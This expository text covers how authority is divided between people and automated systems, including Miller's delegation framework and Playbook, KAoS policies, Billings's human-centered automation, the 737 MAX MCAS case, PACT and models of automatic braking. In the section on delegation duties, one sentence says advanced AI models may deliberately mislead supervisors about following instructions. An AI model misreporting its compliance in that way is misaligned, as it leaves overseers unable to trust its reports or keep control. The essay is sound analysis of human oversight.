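A machine may be allowed to choose its route without being allowed to choose its destination. In level flight, an airliner's navigation display can show an arc at the point where the descent should begin. If the pilot changes the flight plan, Inagaki writes, the computer replaces the arc with a new one. The pilot sets the aim, and the computer works out where the descent should begin.

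Whether something is an aim or a means depends on the level of description. Reaching a target is a means of photographing it, but it is the aim given to the software that plans the route. A designer therefore has to specify the level at which the machine's freedom starts.

Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, uses the "Hail Mary" in American football to illustrate the difficulty. In this play, several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The players can vary their paths and timing endlessly without changing the play, but if the quarterback runs with the ball instead, it is a different play, even if it gains as much ground. Still, a quarterback who cannot throw the pass should run, and needs no permission, because every player knows that the play was a means of gaining ground. Miller calls such shared, unstated priorities a "backplane".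 They are also why the captain does not have to tell the team to leave their guns at home.

Machines have traditionally had no such background, so engineers program in a few replacement aims. Miller's group added its software to existing control systems for unmanned aircraft. Some of these aircraft fly to a designated point if they lose the control signal, replacing the aim their operator set with another. This is a right to change aims, but a narrow one, because the designers have fixed both the condition and the new aim.

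### Warning and interrupting

The right to warn is permission to take up the other party's attention. Although a warning moves no controls, one given at the wrong moment may lead to a worse decision than silence would.

This is why the fire bell stays silent during an airliner's takeoff. Beyond the takeoff decision speed, the aircraft may no longer have enough runway to stop, so the crew normally has to lift off even with an engine on fire. On the Boeing 717, the bell and master warning lights stay off, but a boxed red message still appears on the engine display. On another airliner, the silence starts slightly later, when the nose lifts. If the fire warning is still active when the silence ends, the bell and lights come on immediately.

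The machine keeps its right to inform the crew but temporarily loses its right to interrupt them. If the design treated warning as a single right, the designer would have to choose between letting alarms sound at the worst time and giving the crew no information.

Manufacturers should include in their documentation analyses and tests showing that delayed or inhibited alerts do not harm safety, according to the FAA's *Demonstrating Compliance for Alerts* (2013), a digest of guidance from the US aviation regulator.

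The right to interrupt can also depend on what the supervisor already expects. In an example from Miller (2014), an anesthesiologist supervising several subordinates reviews their plans at the start and then wants periodic updates, but a subordinate may interrupt at any time to report a significant departure from the plan. Miller would have machines give some warnings even earlier, before they carry out an order. For example, a drone's software should warn the pilot if an order would take the drone down to its low-fuel limit.

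### The four rights and the four classes of function

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) propose that automation can apply to four broad classes of function: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. Each class can have its own level of automation, so a machine might acquire nearly all of the information but carry out none of the actions.

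Two of the classes match two of the rights: acquiring information requires permission to perceive, and carrying out an action requires permission to act. The other two, analysis and decision, have no counterpart among the four rights, although Flemisch and colleagues do include choosing an action in their control loop. The omission matters less for analysis than for decisions, because an analysis has no effect until someone acts on it or hears about it, and few designers would bother to forbid one. But a machine that may choose the action and a machine that may only carry out the pilot's choice both have "the right to act", so a designer using the four rights has to specify separately who chooses.

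The classes do not separate changing aims from other decisions. A machine that picks a new route and one that picks a new destination both perform decision selection, and both could be at the same level of automation.

The four classes also have no place for warning the other party, as Inagaki's examples show. When he sorts real equipment into them, three cockpit warning systems fall into three different classes. He puts the silent fire bell under information acquisition, as a case of filtering. The ground proximity system is under analysis because it combines many kinds of data into one picture, and the collision avoidance system is under decision selection because it recommends a maneuver. Each choice is reasonable, but a designer who wanted to know every warning the aircraft may give its crew would have to look through all four classes. The fire bell also fits its class only from the pilots'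 point of view, because the machine already has the information but isn't allowed to ring the bell.

This is only a minor criticism of Parasuraman and colleagues, because they wanted a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Miller (2005) considers their classes a coarse grouping of specific tasks. Instead of calling information acquisition "highly automated", he would say that the machine decides where to point the sensors and reports its decisions to the operator. His description is longer, but it specifies a right to perceive and a duty to inform, and a programmer could implement it.

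### Five ways to delegate

A supervisor who divides authority this finely needs a practical way to express the division. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller identifies five methods and attaches a duty to each. The last column of the table shows the freedom that remains.

| The supervisor gives | The machine must | The machine may choose |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Achieve it, or report that it cannot | Any available means |
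| A plan | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot | Details that the plan leaves open |
| A prohibition | Avoid the named action or state if possible, and report if not | Anything else that serves the task |
| A required step | Include it if possible, and report if not | Everything around that step |
| A policy | Get as much value as it can by the supervisor's ratings | Which outcomes to pursue, and how |

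A machine given a plan to fly an attack on an airfield has completed its task once it has flown the attack, even if the bombs miss. If it is instead given the goal of putting the airfield out of use, its task isn't complete until that happens, and it may try methods that the supervisor never considered. Supervisors can limit this by combining types of instruction, for example by giving a goal and prohibiting a certain valley or type of weapon.

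A policy helps when the supervisor cannot foresee the situation. In the battlefield network, a commander rates the importance of different kinds of requests in advance. Requests for weather information might be rated 0.2, but 0.8 if they come from a reconnaissance task and concern data from a particular satellite for a particular division. The software checks specific rules before general ones and applies the first one that matches.

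Superiors can have policies too. In one of Miller's examples, a unit's own commander rates the importance of a request at 0.9. The next commander up rates it 0.5 and has a rule that the superior's rating prevails, so the result is 0.5. The top commander rates it 0.7 and averages this with the 0.5, giving a final importance of 0.6. The lowest commander can still rate requests freely, but the commanders above have a form of change authority because they choose the formulas that determine how much that rating counts.

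Most of the duties in the table include reporting failure honestly. Miller wrote in 2014 that machines had never deliberately misled a supervisor about following instructions. Designers can no longer assume this of advanced AI models, and a supervisor who cannot trust the reports has less control under every one of these methods.

### One mission through Playbook

Miller's best-known design for delegation is Playbook, named after a sports team's book of prepared plays. A coach can call a complicated play in a word or two because the players already know it. Miller, Funk and colleagues proposed the design in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (2002) for situations where one or a few people direct several vehicles. *Delegation Architectures* follows a mission through a prototype, built with Honeywell Laboratories, for planning unmanned combat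 aircraft flights before takeoff.

The mission leader first sees three plays on the screen: interdiction, airfield denial and suppression of enemy air defenses. The leader chooses airfield denial. This is delegation by plan, but at such a high level that nearly everything is still undecided. The software and the leader share a task model, which already defines the mission as flying in, attacking and flying out, perhaps with an attack on air defenses before or during the main attack.

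The software cannot determine where the plan's steps should happen, so the leader must mark four places on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Any plan the software produces must include all four. The leader may also pick the aircraft or leave that to the software.

The leader can now press "Finish Plan", and an automatic planner fills in the rest. A workable plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections, presumably the play and the four places. If the target is too far away for the fuel on board, the planner has no right to pick a nearer one and reports that it cannot find a plan within the leader's instructions.

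A leader who wants more control can open up any part of the plan. Selecting the inbound flight brings up a template where the leader chooses between flying in formation and flying dispersed. The template also divides the leg into a takeoff and one or more flights to a location. The leader can set a height limit for the takeoff, add waypoints, or specify details down to the basic maneuvers that the aircraft's control software can perform. At any point the leader can stop and leave the rest to the planner. During the flight, a separate component makes small adjustments as conditions change.

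The leader therefore decides how much to delegate for each part of the mission, and can specify the attack in detail while leaving the flight home entirely to the machine. This arrangement builds in Miller's requirement that the supervisor keep authority to match the overall responsibility.

The prototype supported only plans and required steps. Miller thought that adding prohibitions would need a modest addition and adding goals would need a slight change to the task model, while policies existed only in separate systems. He called the work a proof of concept and had not yet run rigorous trials with users. He also warned that delegating to a badly trained or badly matched subordinate can cause more work than it saves.

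### What an agent can, may and must do

Miller's prohibitions require the machine to avoid the forbidden action "if possible" and to report if it is not possible. They leave open whether the machine may then take the action. For weapons or private data, a designer would usually want a stricter prohibition.

Jeffrey Bradshaw and his co-workers take a stricter approach in KAoS, their framework for governing software agents. They keep what an agent is able to do apart from what it is permitted and obliged to do. A policy in KAoS is an enforceable constraint on an action, and it specifies who performs the action and in what situation. An authorization policy permits or forbids the action. An obligation policy requires it or waives a requirement. For a drone that takes photographs, the four kinds might look like this (the examples are invented):

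- *Permission:* The drone may change its route while it has a working radio link.
- *Prohibition:* The drone may not film within the boundary of a hospital.
- *Obligation:* The drone must report its position every minute.
- *Waiver:* The drone need not report its position during radio silence.

Each policy names the agent, the action and the situation, which leaves less room for ambiguous wording like "triggers transitions" in the HAVEit documents. Because the framework imposes the policies on the agents, a ban can hold even if an agent's own planning favors the forbidden action.

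The three categories correspond to terms from the previous section. Ability is what an agent can do, authority is what it may do, and responsibility includes what it must do. A designer can then check each policy against the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority and authority should not exceed ability. If one policy obliges the drone to photograph a building and another forbids it to film there, the drone cannot comply with both. If the drone has no camera, it cannot meet the obligation even without the prohibition.

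Obligations also matter, because a machine with only a right to warn could stay silent forever without breaking a rule. The airliner's warning system is forbidden to ring the fire bell during the critical seconds of takeoff, but once they are over it must ring the bell if the fire warning is still active.

### The rights in one system

The table below is the author's illustration, not a design from the literature. It divides rights between an operator and an unarmed drone on a photography mission. "May use" means the party may exercise the right within its present limits. "May change" means the party may also alter those limits or decide who has the right, which is change authority over that right alone. "May only propose" means the party must ask whoever can decide.

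| Right | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive: point the drone's own camera | May change | May use |
| Perceive: see pictures from another unit's drone | May only propose | May only propose |
| Act: fly the route | May change | May use |
| Act: descend below the minimum height | May change | May only propose |
| Change the aim: pick another target | May change | May only propose |
| Change the aim: break off and fly home | May use | May change |
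| Warn: send routine progress reports | May change | May use |
| Warn: sound the low-fuel alarm | May only propose | May use |

The operator has change authority in five of the eight rows, and the drone does most of the flying. The second row has no "may use" entry because the pictures belong to another unit and both parties have to ask for them.

The machine has change authority only in the row on flying home. The operator may order the drone home at any time, but if the radio link fails, the drone takes over that decision and returns it to the operator when the link recovers. The operator could not make the decision in the meantime, since no order would get through.

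In the last row, the operator can ask the designers to change the low-fuel alarm but cannot mute it. An operator absorbed in the pictures would find muting convenient, but is also the most likely to miss a falling fuel gauge.

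## The view that only people should change who is in control

Many aviation researchers believe that a person should make the final decision about who is in control, a view they call human-centered automation. They would let machines make that decision in very few cases, such as when a drone's radio link fails and it flies itself home, which few people would object to.

Billings (1991) developed this view for NASA in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. Accident rates in US air transport were steady or falling at the time, but a few crashes had come from the way crews and automation interacted. Billings starts from the premise that pilots bear ultimate responsibility for a flight's safety, and that US regulations give the captain almost unlimited authority to match. To command, pilots must be involved in the flight, and to be involved they must be informed. They must also be able to monitor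 the automation, which therefore has to behave predictably. Because people make mistakes too, the automation should monitor the pilots. Pilots need to know what the automation is set to do, and the automation needs information about what the pilots intend.

### A strong form and a weak form

"The person must be in command" can be read in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, only people may start a change of control, and a machine may at most propose one. The weak sense allows a machine to start a change as long as people can always reverse it.

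The HAVEit car follows the strong form in ordinary driving, when it may suggest a mode but not select one. The MD-11 airliner came closer to the weak form. After certain failures, it rearranged its own subsystems without the pilots' approval. Pilots could undo this by switching the affected system back to manual, although Billings notes that they were not encouraged to.

Inagaki, citing Billings and the engineer David Woods, states the principle in its strong form, which is that only the human operator may decide how and when the allocation of functions changes. Billings's 1991 version is looser. He lets automation take command in situations that people have defined beforehand, and he asks designers to let pilots exceed normal operating limits unless there are "truly compelling reasons" not to. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the FAA's design standard, sets a firm rule that automated systems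 "shall" keep the user in command and a softer one that they "should" let the user override them, except when the user has too little time to decide. Few defenders of the principle seem to hold the strong form without exceptions.

Some designs violate both forms of this view. Billings describes engine controllers that cut an engine to idle when they detect it turning too fast, whether or not the other engines are running. Pilots could not disable this feature. Billings calls such automation potentially "insubordinate".

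### Why people should decide

Billings argues mainly from responsibility. If the captain answers for the flight, a machine that can take the controls leaves the captain answering for decisions that the captain did not make. Flemisch and colleagues' rule that responsibility should not exceed authority supports the same conclusion, and some laws require an override for similar reasons. But the argument supports the weak form of the view about as well as the strong form. A captain also answers for what the co-pilot does, and co-pilots often act first. The captain needs to be able to step in in time to affect the outcome, but doesn't need to be the only one who can act first. Lawmakers could also fix the mismatch between responsibility and authority by making the manufacturer answer for whatever the machine does after it takes over.

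Machines also fail, and Billings stresses that digital computers tend to fail in unpredicted ways. Inagaki argues that because computers can fail, operators may have to constantly watch one that is allowed to reassign tasks, which would add to the workload it was meant to reduce. A second machine could monitor the first, but it would need monitoring too. Billings makes the same point about warning systems that detect the failure of other warning systems.

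People are not very good at this kind of watching either. Billings describes two takeoff accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, in which the crews had apparently not checked that the aircraft was set up for takeoff. The warning systems that should have caught the omission failed. Designers had meant them as a backup, but years of reliable service may have led the crews to treat them as the main check. This is a serious problem for the weak form, because the right to reverse a machine's decision is useless to someone who has stopped checking what the machine decides. The strong form does better, since a machine that waits for a person is much less likely to take over unnoticed.

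Another argument is that unexpected changes confuse people even when nothing has failed. Billings cites the psychologist Earl Wiener's report that pilots of highly automated aircraft often ask "What's it doing now?" and "Why is it doing that?" In one case, aircraft that should have turned onto the path towards the runway occasionally turned the opposite way. In another, an automatic mode allowed aircraft to descend at idle thrust without regard to the minimum safe altitude.

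Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, treat automation surprises as more than isolated glitches. *A Philosophy of Automation*, a paper from the engineering society SAE, objects to using automation to take critical decisions away from a commander and to leaving the commander unsure what the automation is doing. The FAA advises against adaptive automation that steps in unexpectedly or when the user may not want help. The risk is greatest during the handover of control. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) warns that a handover can end in catastrophe if the cockpit automation manages it badly.

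Leaving every change to people does not remove the confusion, though. In an incident that Billings takes from a 1976 report, a wide-body airliner approached the runway in a mode where the pilot's movements of the control column went through the autopilot. The crew did not notice that the autopilot was still engaged. Just above the runway, the aircraft seemed to hang in the air with its nose 14 degrees up, and its tail struck the ground. The crew had lost track of who was doing what, even though the machine had not taken anything over. A clear display of the current control distribution would help under either form of the principle.

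Finally, people know their own aims, which a machine cannot infer from the controls. Billings writes that someone who tries to release the cabin pressure in flight is probably making a mistake, but might be clearing smoke. A computer also cannot distinguish a pilot who has decided to do nothing from one who has failed to act. In one incident, the pilots of a modern wide-body airliner had to bank 50 degrees to avoid a collision. A machine that took the controls to correct such a bank could have caused the collision.

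For the cabin pressure, Billings suggests that the machine ask for confirmation first, which takes a moment and leaves the decision with the pilot. The strength of the argument depends on how well a machine can infer what people want. At Cali, full thrust with the speed brake still out left little doubt about what the pilots wanted, and present-day AI models can infer far more than the autopilots of 1991 could. The argument will probably weaken as machines improve, but that improvement alone will not change who is responsible for the outcome.

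### A window that the supervisor can widen or narrow

If people have to start every change, they might seem to face a great deal of switching. Miller's work on delegation offers a way to reduce it, because a supervisor can hand over authority in large pieces or small ones. Miller lists six requirements for a delegation relationship:

1. The supervisor stays responsible for the outcome and keeps the authority that goes with that responsibility.
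2. The supervisor can give instructions at any level of detail, from a loose outline to exact steps.
3. The subordinate knows the work and can do a substantial part of it.
4. The supervisor knows what the subordinate can and cannot do, and gives tighter instructions and more oversight where there is doubt.
5. The two share a language for tasks, goals and limits that is easy to use in the time available.
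6. Each act of delegation creates a window of authority within which the subordinate may act.

A wider window takes more work off the supervisor, and the fourth requirement gives the supervisor a basis for choosing how wide to make it. Suppose a drone operator starts by approving each waypoint. After the software has planned a few good routes, the operator lets it choose the whole route, then goes back to approving waypoints when the weather turns bad. The software makes hundreds of decisions along the way, but only the operator changes the size of its window, so the arrangement satisfies the strong form even though the machine does most of the flying.

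The requirements also make the strong form demanding for the supervisor, who has to keep an accurate picture of the machine's abilities and find the time to communicate each change in words or by pressing buttons.

Gloria Calhoun, who studies how people supervise automated systems, came to accept this drawback. *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) traces the shift. In a 2012 conference paper, Calhoun and colleagues expected adaptable automation to make operators less complacent, more attentive and more confident, but also to increase operators' workload. They concluded that an adaptive scheme might work better overall. By 2022 Calhoun was arguing that human authority should come first. The 2025 study links this argument to concerns about transparency, trust and accountability as machines become more autonomous.

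Calhoun's 2022 case is partly a complaint about research priorities. By Calhoun's count, publications on adaptive automation outnumber those on adaptable automation ten to one. Researchers have therefore learned a lot about when a machine should switch but little about how to make switching easy for a person. Calhoun wants them to spend less effort demonstrating the best adaptive system and more testing adaptable automation with efficient interfaces.

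This seems right but incomplete. If an operator has to search through menus to change the level of automation, a comparison with an automatic switch partly tests the menus. But human switching is not necessarily better just because it has been neglected, and only experiments that compare it with machine switching can show whether people choose well when the interface is good.

### The override on the Boeing 737 MAX

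The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that a right to override can be of little use when it is hard to exercise. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In a paper, Mumaw, a human factors researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, and his co-authors attribute both accidents to the crews' inability to overcome the effects of a single automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had designed MCAS to make the new aircraft pitch, and feel to the pilot, like the previous generation of 737.

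Pilots trim an airliner by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the nose appeared too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down, without the pilot's approval. Official investigations in Indonesia and the United States found that MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high.

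Boeing originally planned to let MCAS move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development. Flight control engineers would say that this gave it more "authority", in the physical sense. The limit applied to each activation, not to the total movement. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with trim switches on the control column, but if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again.

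To remove MCAS from control altogether, a crew had to flip two cutout switches between the seats and then turn a wheel by hand to trim the aircraft. They first had to work out that the trim was the problem. Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manual, and the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down trim, but on the MAX it did not stop MCAS. A committee of the US House of Representatives later reported that in 2012, years before the aircraft entered service, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

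The Lion Air captain trimmed the nose back up more than twenty times, but the crew never used the cutout switches. The evening before, a different crew had experienced the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used them too, since Boeing had by then told airlines about the procedure. But the engines were still at takeoff thrust and the aircraft was flying very fast, so the force of the air on the tail made the trim wheel extremely hard to turn. The flight data indicate that the crew switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

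The 737 MAX nominally satisfied the weak form of the principle, because pilots could reverse everything MCAS did. But they first had to identify which function had acted, amid other alarms, and then correct the trim while they still had enough height. Using the cutout switches to override MCAS made the correction harder, because the switches also disabled the electric trim that the pilots needed next.

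The MCAS case is much weaker evidence for the strong form. It would make little sense to have a pilot approve a trim correction every time the nose rises too high, and Boeing's redesigned MCAS still activates by itself. It now compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counteract with the column alone.

### Help when people are too busy to ask for it

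Rouse made the main objection to the strong form of this view in 1988. People need help most when they are overloaded, which is also when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it. Inagaki quotes Rouse's reasoning that someone with the capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. Rouse concluded that the aid will sometimes have to initiate the change in control.

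Billings's own evidence supports this. Field studies suggested that cockpit automation could reduce workload when it was already low and increase it when it was already high, during climbs and especially descents. Much of the added work came from using the flight management computer, and this work was heaviest when air traffic controllers changed a clearance late in the descent. The FAA adds that tired users may not recognize the best time to hand over a task.

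One way to meet the objection is to have the machine propose the change, so that the pilot only has to press a button. Billings suggests that requiring consent could keep pilots more involved than letting the machine go ahead unless somebody objects, but concedes that nobody yet knew how to stop consent from becoming perfunctory. And a pilot who is busy with an engine fire may not read the proposal.

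A better reply is that people can decide in advance, as supervisors do with Miller's policies. Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT) applies this idea to the cockpit of a fast military jet. Robert Taylor and co-workers at Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency developed it around 2000 for an experimental "cognitive cockpit", in which a computer monitored the tactical situation and the pilot's state. PACT has six levels of authority.

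| Level | What the computer may do | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | Nothing | Everything |
| At call | Give advice if asked | Asks for advice, decides and acts |
| Advisory | Offer advice unasked | Accepts or ignores it, and acts |
| In support | Advise, and act once authorized | Authorizes the action |
| Direct support | Announce an action and carry it out unless stopped | May revoke the action |
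| Automatic | Act alone | May only interrupt |

PACT resembles a shorter version of the ten-level scale, but pilots themselves use it to set a level for each task before the flight, in what the developers describe as a contract with the automation. They can change the levels in the air, and can also agree to rules that change a level automatically in particular circumstances.

In an invented example, a pilot is planning a flight near enemy missiles. The pilot sets route changes to "advisory", because there will be time to think about them, and decoy release to "in support", so the computer needs authorization each time. The pilot also agrees beforehand that if a missile is close and the pilot has not responded within two seconds, decoy release will switch to "automatic" until the threat has passed. When that happens during a hard turn, the computer releases the decoys. The pilot does not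 have to divert attention to ask for help, which answers Rouse's objection for this task.

Whether PACT satisfies the principle depends on when a person has to make the decision. The machine starts the change, which the strong form forbids. But the pilot chose the rule in advance, so the machine has only a narrow, conditional change authority that the pilot granted and can withdraw. Someone who holds the principle because of responsibility can probably accept this, but someone who holds it to prevent surprises has less reason to, since the rule can still startle a pilot who agreed to it hours earlier. As with the HAVEit car's emergency takeovers, a false alarm would trigger the rule just as a real threat would.

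MCAS also acted on a condition that people had set beforehand, so Billings's exception for situations defined in advance could cover it as well as PACT. But PACT pilots choose the condition themselves, or at least agree to it, and can withdraw permission with one selection. Boeing's engineers chose the condition for MCAS, and the Lion Air pilots could not have learned about it from their manual. PACT could become more like MCAS if pilots stopped making real choices. A pilot who accepts the default levels for thirty tasks without reading them is giving, in advance, the same perfunctory consent that worried Billings.

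## The view that machines should take control in defined situations

A PACT pilot decides before the flight when the computer may act alone. Most car drivers have never made such a decision about their brakes, and an emergency leaves no time to ask them. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba, and Thomas Sheridan, a co-author of the ten-level scale, argue in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (2012) that a machine may have to take control by itself in that situation. They do not want machines to hold change authority in general, but they claim that a machine that takes over can be indispensable when safety depends on a fast response, even for designers who otherwise want people in command.

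Rouse's objection that overloaded people cannot ask for help is part of the case for letting machines take control. Distracted drivers are even worse off, because they don't know they need help. Inagaki (2006), in *Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation*, cites a Japanese analysis of 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001. In 37.9% of them, the driver neither braked nor steered. The sample leaves out drivers who reacted in time to avoid a collision, so it cannot show how often drivers fail to react, but it suggests that automatic braking could have helped in many of these collisions.

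### Two ways to get it wrong

Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish two mismatches between what a person does and what the situation requires. In one, a needed action is missing, as when the car ahead brakes hard and a driver looking at a phone fails to brake. In the other, a wrong action is under way, as when a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming from behind. In either case the machine can warn the driver or act itself, by braking in the first case and resisting the steering in the second.

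If the computer never made mistakes, it would clearly be better for it to act than to only warn the driver, since people need time to interpret warnings and sometimes ignore them. Inagaki and Sheridan therefore ask what happens when the computer can be wrong about the traffic, the driver or both.

### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

When the needed action is braking, the computer first judges whether the traffic situation is dangerous. If so, it checks whether the driver is braking, and it intervenes only if it concludes that the driver is not. Four probabilities describe how well this works:

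- *d* is the probability that the computer recognizes a real danger.
- *n* is the probability that it recognizes that the driver is not braking.
- *r* is the probability that a warned driver responds and avoids the accident.
- *f* is the probability that it sees a danger in a safe situation.

If the computer's errors about traffic and about the driver are independent, the probabilities multiply. When there is a real danger and the driver is doing nothing,

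P(a warning prevents the accident) = *d* × *n* × *r*

P(automatic braking prevents the accident) = *d* × *n*

When the situation is safe and the driver is not braking, either system intervenes wrongly with probability *f* × *n*.

The table uses invented numbers, with *d* = 0.98, *n* = 0.99, *r* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.01.

| Situation, with the driver not braking | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
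| Dangerous: accident prevented | 0.776 | 0.970 |
| Safe: wrong intervention | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Out of 1,000 drivers who fail to react to a danger, automatic braking saves 970 and a warning saves 776. Because *r* cannot be more than 1, braking in this model always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning. The two systems also make wrong interventions equally often. A false warning annoys the driver and may teach them to distrust the system, while false braking may cause a rear-end collision.

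(The computer can also intervene when the driver is already braking. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this to be rare, because a car can easily sense its own brake pedal, and the driver would only feel slightly stronger braking than expected.)

The best argument for this view is that a system that brakes automatically can wait for stronger evidence of danger than one that only warns the driver. Waiting lets a computer collect more information and make fewer false judgments of danger, but it also delays the warning and leaves the driver less time to react. Automatic braking avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the driver's reaction.

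Inagaki also reports 3,000 computer simulations of a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead but can brake only gently. The simulated driver had five psychological states, from inactive to overexcited, and tended to become less vigilant when the drive was peaceful and the system kept working. When the car ahead braked hard, there were significantly more rear-end collisions if the system only gave an alert than if it also braked automatically when the driver did not respond. There were no collisions when the system gave the alert and braked at the same time. The researchers built the drop in vigilance into the model, so other evidence is needed to show that real drivers behave this way.

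### When false braking costs too much

The formulas do not account for how bad an accident or a false intervention would be, and the comparison depends heavily on both. The break-even calculation below is the author's own and uses the same invented numbers.

Let *q* be the share of cases in which the danger is real, *A* the cost of an accident, and *C* the extra cost of a false braking compared with a false warning. The driver is not braking in any of the cases. Automatic braking prevents 0.194 more accidents per dangerous case than a warning does, and it brakes falsely in 0.0099 of safe cases. It is therefore the better choice when

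0.194 × *q* × *A* > 0.0099 × (1 − *q*) × *C*

The last column of the table assumes that an accident costs $100,000.

| How often the danger is real | False brakings for each extra accident prevented | Most that a false braking may cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 100 | 5 | $19,800 |
| 1 case in 10,000 | 510 | $196 |
| 1 case in 1,000,000 | 51,000 | $1.96 |

In the middle row, suppose one false braking in 500 causes a rear-end collision that also costs $100,000. The average false braking then costs $200, and a warning is the better choice, even though it lets more of the original accidents happen.

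A car checks the road many times a minute and nearly all of those moments are safe, so the bottom row is more realistic. To make automatic braking worthwhile there, engineers have to reduce *f* from one in a hundred to about one in a million, which would bring false brakings back to five per accident, as in the top row. Raising *d* from 0.98 to a perfect 1 would help far less, because it increases the benefit by only 2%.

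The harms are also hard to estimate. When a car brakes unnecessarily, the driver behind, who did not choose the system, bears part of the harm. Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas show that machine control prevents more accidents if it works as assumed, but whether a particular car should have it depends on the values of *q*, *f* and *C*, which the formulas don't provide.

### Errors that coincide and brakes that fail

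Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the computer's two kinds of error are independent. Dependence between the computer's errors and the driver's would be more damaging, and it can arise when fog or a low sun blinds the camera and the driver at the same time.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the computer detects 980 of 1,000 dangers and the driver misses 50. If their errors are independent, the computer should detect 49 of the 50 dangers the driver misses. But if 15 of the computer's 20 misses occur in fog that also makes the driver miss the danger, it detects only 35 of those 50. Automatic braking then prevents 69% of the accidents the driver would have had, instead of 97%. Warnings become less effective in the same proportion, so braking still prevents more accidents than warnings do, but its benefit is smaller while the number of false brakings stays the same.

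The errors can also coincide because the driver has come to rely on the machine. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, describes a test of this in which twenty students used a cruise control that could not brake hard enough for emergencies. In the first three trials, the students judged for themselves when to take over. In the next seven, they received a correct alert to brake whenever the car ahead slowed sharply. In the eleventh, the alert did not come, and the students reacted significantly later because they had begun to treat silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

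Japanese regulators had the same worry about automatic emergency brakes. For years, manufacturers in Japan offered them only to reduce the damage from a collision, not to avoid one, in case drivers stopped watching the road. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, replies that drivers rarely see an emergency brake work and gain almost nothing by relying on it, since it acts for only a few seconds. Cruise control, by contrast, works for long periods and frees the driver to do other things. This seems right, although having both in a car may encourage the driver to relax during ordinary driving and then depend on the emergency brake.

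The model's other large assumption is that automatic braking always works once the computer decides to brake. It may fail on ice or when the computer has waited too long. With the numbers above, and if every driver who responds to a warning avoids the accident, automatic braking has to work at least 80% of the time to prevent as many accidents as a warning. At 75%, it would prevent 72.8% of the accidents, compared with 77.6% for the warning.

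Designers can avoid most of this problem by having the car warn first and brake only when the driver does not respond. Even brakes that work 75% of the time then bring the total to about 0.92. The advanced emergency brakes that Inagaki describes work this way.

### Hard and soft protection

A wrong action is harder to deal with than a missing one. To stop a dangerous lane change, the computer has to notice that the driver is about to make it, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then check the next lane. It can then do one of three things:

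- It can sound a warning.
- It can make the steering wheel stiffer, so that the driver can still change lanes by pushing harder. This is *soft protection*.
- It can ignore the driver's steering for a while, so that the driver cannot change lanes at all. This is *hard protection*.

If the computer detects 90% of intended lane changes and 98% of the dangers, hard protection prevents 0.90 × 0.98 = 88.2% of the accidents. Soft protection prevents fewer because some drivers will push through the resistance. If 85% of drivers give up instead, it prevents 0.882 × 0.85 = 75.0%. The same formula applies to warnings, with the share of drivers who heed them replacing the 85%.

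When the computer wrongly judges a lane change unsafe, hard protection prevents it, while soft protection only makes the driver push harder on the wheel. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that such errors can be made very rare, because engineers prefer false alarms to missed dangers and no single threshold suits both a cautious driver and a skilled one. But if the computer wrongly infers that the driver wants to change lanes, silent protection may do no harm. The driver would feel the resistance only if they turned the wheel, while a false warning would annoy them whether or not they turned it.

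Inagaki (2018) describes a case in which hard protection can lead to a collision. A tanker full of gasoline brakes suddenly, too close for the driver behind to stop. The driver swerves without checking the next lane, where another car is approaching. If the system locks the steering, the driver hits the tanker. The formula gives the probability that the computer stops an unsafe action. Because the computer correctly identified the lane change as unsafe, the formula counts this as an accident prevented, even though the lane change may have been the best option left.

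Airliners have used both kinds of protection for decades to help keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely. In normal operation, an Airbus A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees however far the pilot pushes the sidestick, and other hard limits stop the pilot from stalling it. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel becomes heavier beyond about 35 degrees of bank, but the pilot can still turn it further. The pilots in Billings's example, who had to bank 50 degrees to avoid a collision, could have done so in either aircraft. A hard limit will rarely interfere if designers set it well outside anything a pilot is likely to need. A lane-change block has no such margin, because drivers change lanes all the time.

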